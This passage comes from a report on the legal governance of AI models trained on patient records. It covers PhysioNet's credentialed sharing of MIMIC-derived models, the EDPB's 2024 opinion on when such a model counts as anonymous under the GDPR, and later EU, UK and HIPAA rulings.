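An institution that has trained a model on patient records can keep the weights locked up with the data, as NHS England did, or publish them for anyone to download. The maintainers of the MIMIC hospital data at MIT take a middle course. They ask researchers to share derived models only on PhysioNet, the online repository that distributes MIMIC, under the same agreement as the data (see section 1), so researchers must qualify for the weights in the same way as for the records. Under the agreement, users must not try to identify patients or share their access, and they must report anything they find that could identify someone.

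Under this rule, developers don't have to prove that a model has memorised nothing, which section 8 showed is difficult. But a hospital can't simply download a model trained on MIMIC and use it, and a harmless small classifier that predicts readmission is restricted as much as a language model that can reproduce notes.

In *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), PhysioNet also prohibits researchers from letting an outside AI service store the data, and strongly recommends that they run language models on their own computers. It warns that even services that promise not to keep data may log or cache what users send, and that it cannot check whether they do.

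The rule binds only people who have signed the agreement, and it doesn't remove copies already available elsewhere. DeepInfra, a commercial host, offers a version of Bio+Clinical BERT dated March 2023. People can use this encoder, which was trained on all the MIMIC notes, without agreeing to anything with PhysioNet. Public websites could close this gap by applying the same check. A test page on Hugging Face, where many developers publish their models, requires a PhysioNet username and releases the files only to people with the right credentials.

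### When a model counts as anonymous in Europe

The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so it does not stop a hospital from publishing an anonymous model. If the model is not anonymous, the hospital needs a legal basis for sharing it and, because health data is special-category data, an exception under Article 9.

National regulators had no common position on whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data until December 2024, when the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings them together, issued an opinion at Ireland's request. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that such a model is always anonymous, and asks regulators to judge each model separately. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining data about a person in the training set is insignificant, whether by extracting it directly from the weights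 or by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the time and money it would need and who has access to the model.

This likelihood has to be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough. A model that leaks nothing about 99.9% of patients could still fail because of the other 0.1%. Knolle and colleagues found this uneven pattern with membership inference.

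The family-practice model of Ronaghi and colleagues would probably fail the test if the GDPR applied to it, because billing staff have the appointment details that made it reproduce patients' charts. The coded-record model of Stibbe and colleagues, which did little better than guessing on the random labels, is more likely to pass. A regulator might still ask for a stronger attack or a test on rare diagnoses.

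The EDPB expects less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use than for a public one, because fewer people could attack it. Foresight's locked environment would therefore count in its favour, although the board also asks regulators to consider unintended disclosure. The developer has to supply the evidence, and regulators can look at how it chose and reduced the training data, whether it used differential privacy, how many weights the model has relative to the amount of data, and which attacks it tested. The board notes that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks in that test. If a regulator cannot conclude from the documents that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to account for its use of personal data.

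The opinion also covers models that were trained unlawfully. If such a model still holds personal data, a hospital should check where the training data came from before adopting it, and check more carefully if the hospital's use is risky. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim anonymity, and patients whose records were used unlawfully could have grounds to complain about the training but not about the model.

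Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a more lenient view in July 2024, arguing that a large language model stores no personal data because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only statistical relations between them. On that view, patients have rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over its weights. The EDPB agrees that models usually contain no records that someone could pick out directly, but it reasons that information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it, as long as someone can extract it by reasonable means. The extraction experiments support the EDPB's view for models that reproduce their training notes, while Hamburg's argument fits better where a model has learned only what many patients share.

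### Later rulings in the EU and the UK

Courts have since ruled on who must be able to identify a person for data to count as personal, though not in cases about trained models. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key, but not for a recipient that has no realistic way of identifying anyone. This could mean that a hospital must treat the weights of a model it trained as personal data, while a company that receives them need not. The company would have a weaker case if it also held information that could help identify patients, such as a list of the hospital's appointments.

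The EDPB's opinion does not bind the UK, which has left the EU but kept a very similar law. Under the ICO's guidance, as medConfidential quotes it, pseudonymised data is still personal data. According to the law firm Bevan Brittan (2026), the Court of Appeal has since overturned a lower tribunal's finding that data stolen in a cyberattack on the retailer DSG was not personal. The judges held that the question is whether the company that held the data could identify the people, not whether the thief could. They feared that companies would otherwise have no duty to guard against an attacker who couldn't tell whose data it was.

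If British courts applied the same approach to a model, a hospital that still has its patients' records could not excuse poor security by arguing that a thief would see only medical histories without names. The hospital could match those histories to its patients, so they would be personal data in its hands. But the ruling concerns stored data, and a court would first have to accept that the model's weights contain such data.

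### HIPAA

HIPAA covers hospitals, insurers, and the companies that handle identifiable health information for them. Its rules were written for records and do not mention trained models. If a hospital has de-identified its notes by either route in section 7, HIPAA doesn't cover a model trained on them, even if the model can reproduce a history that is unique to one patient. For example, the restrictions on models derived from MIMIC come from PhysioNet's agreement, not from HIPAA.

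HIPAA's test is therefore whether the hospital properly de-identified the data before training, while the EDPB assesses the finished model. American and European law could treat Foresight differently. If medConfidential is right that the dates in Foresight's records were left untouched, the records would not meet Safe Harbor, which requires removing every part of a date except the year, so an American hospital with similar data would have needed an expert to certify that the risk of identifying patients was very small.

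HIPAA is less clear about models trained on identifiable notes, like the one Ronaghi and colleagues studied. A hospital can often use such notes for its own operations without asking patients, and for research if patients consent or a review board waives consent. If the model's output revealed to an outsider that a named patient had HIV, that would be a disclosure like any other. It is less clear whether a hospital discloses patients' information merely by sharing the weights. One can argue that it does, because HIPAA protects identifiable health information in any form, and the recipient could extract it with the right prompt. A developer could reply that weights are not a record of anyone, and that most of what they encode is general medicine.

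A hospital that wants to publish such a model could ask an expert to assess the weights, as it would a dataset, and certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The expert would have to rely on attacks like those in the earlier sections, and the certificate would have the same limits as any other audit. After publication, HIPAA does little to restrain the people who download the weights, because most of them are not hospitals or insurers and do not work for one.
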